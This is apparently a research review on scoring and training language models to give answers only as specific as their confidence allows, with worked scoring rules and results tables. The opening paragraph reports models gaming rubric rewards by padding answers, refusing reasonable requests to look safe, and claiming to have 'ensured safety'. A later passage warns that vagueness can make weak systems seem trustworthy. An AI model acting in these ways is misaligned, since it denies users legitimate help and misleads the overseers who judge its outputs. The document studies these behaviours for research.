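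Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list several ways models exploit rubrics. A model can pad its answer to look complete, refuse reasonable requests to score well on safety, or simply write that it has "ensured safety". The survey also cites work from 2022 in which too much training on a set of written principles led to boilerplate language. Boilerplate makes answers bland by adding safe phrases, whereas precision rewards encourage a model to leave facts out.

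### When the vaguer answer is the honest one

A vague answer can be accurate rather than evasive. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor, was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The correct date is 1 December 1958, so each of these was wrong, although the model had evidently learned the year. The answer "1958" would have been true and would have accurately reflected what the model had learned.

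Most question-answering tests compare an answer with a reference at a single level of detail, so they may mark "1958" wrong if the reference is a more exact date. Yona and colleagues built a set of about 12,000 questions, each with correct answers ranging from specific to general, such as Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England for a birthplace. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level. Its informativeness score is exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is 1 for the most specific level, 2 for the next and so on. With λ at 0.69, each step toward a vaguer answer halves this score.

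They also tested a way to produce such answers. The model answers a question several times, and a language model then states what the answers have in common. For one version of Google's PaLM 2, this reduced wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" when unsure reduced errors by about as much, but the model declined to answer 20% of the questions, compared with 7% under the new method. With the new method, it gave a correct but less specific answer 20% of the time. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since guessing "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name is easier than guessing the town where someone was born.

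Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, base the credit on how much an answer narrows down the possibilities. For dates, they start from a span of 1,000 years and treat a single day as the finest answer. A correct answer that covers a period of W years earns

log(1,000 / W) / log(1,000 × 365)

so a correct day earns 1, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A wrong answer loses 1 point at any level of detail, and no answer scores 0.

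Suppose a model is trying to date an event that it is fairly sure took place in the 1890s.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Credit if right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact date | 30% | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| Year | 60% | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| "In the 1890s" | 95% | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| "In the 19th century" | 99% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| No answer | – | – | 0 |

"In the 1890s" has the best expected score. Naming the century is safer but scores too few points, so the scoring rule doesn't reward more vagueness than the uncertainty justifies. A model certain of the decade should name a year only if it is more than 88% sure of the year.

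The credit for a correct answer is a rescaled log score. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over ten years instead of a thousand gives the true year 100 times as much probability, and the formula's numerator is the logarithm of that ratio. The penalty for a wrong answer is limited, unlike the log score's.

Ellinger and Groh trained four models to choose their level of detail. They sampled 20 answers to each question about when or where a famous person was born or died, and used the most specific information that at least 16 answers shared as the training target. If the answers gave different days in 1879, the target was "1879". If fewer than 16 agreed on anything, it was "I don't know". For comparison, they also cut the untrained models' answers to a single level of detail, such as the year, and chose whichever level scored best on the test. The table gives the scores for dates,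 multiplied by 100.

| Model | Before training | Best fixed level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

Cutting every answer to the same level of detail helped a great deal, which suggests that much of the original loss came from details the models didn't know. Compared with this uniform cut, training did clearly better for Ministral and Qwen, about the same for LFM and worse for Gemma. On other kinds of question, all four trained models were more likely to give a less specific answer where the original model had been less confident. But when a model repeats the same mistake 16 times, training teaches it to state that mistake.

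Other researchers apply the idea to long answers. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) replaces details with more general statements when the model's confidence in them falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the text more reliable but less detailed. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) does something similar for each claim, and warns that vagueness alone could make a weak system seem trustworthy. It recommends reporting both how much specific detail remains and how much of the answer the evidence supports.

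Ellinger and Groh ranked a correct answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a wrong answer, and considered detail only when both answers were correct. Under this rule, generic answers such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model, before and after training.
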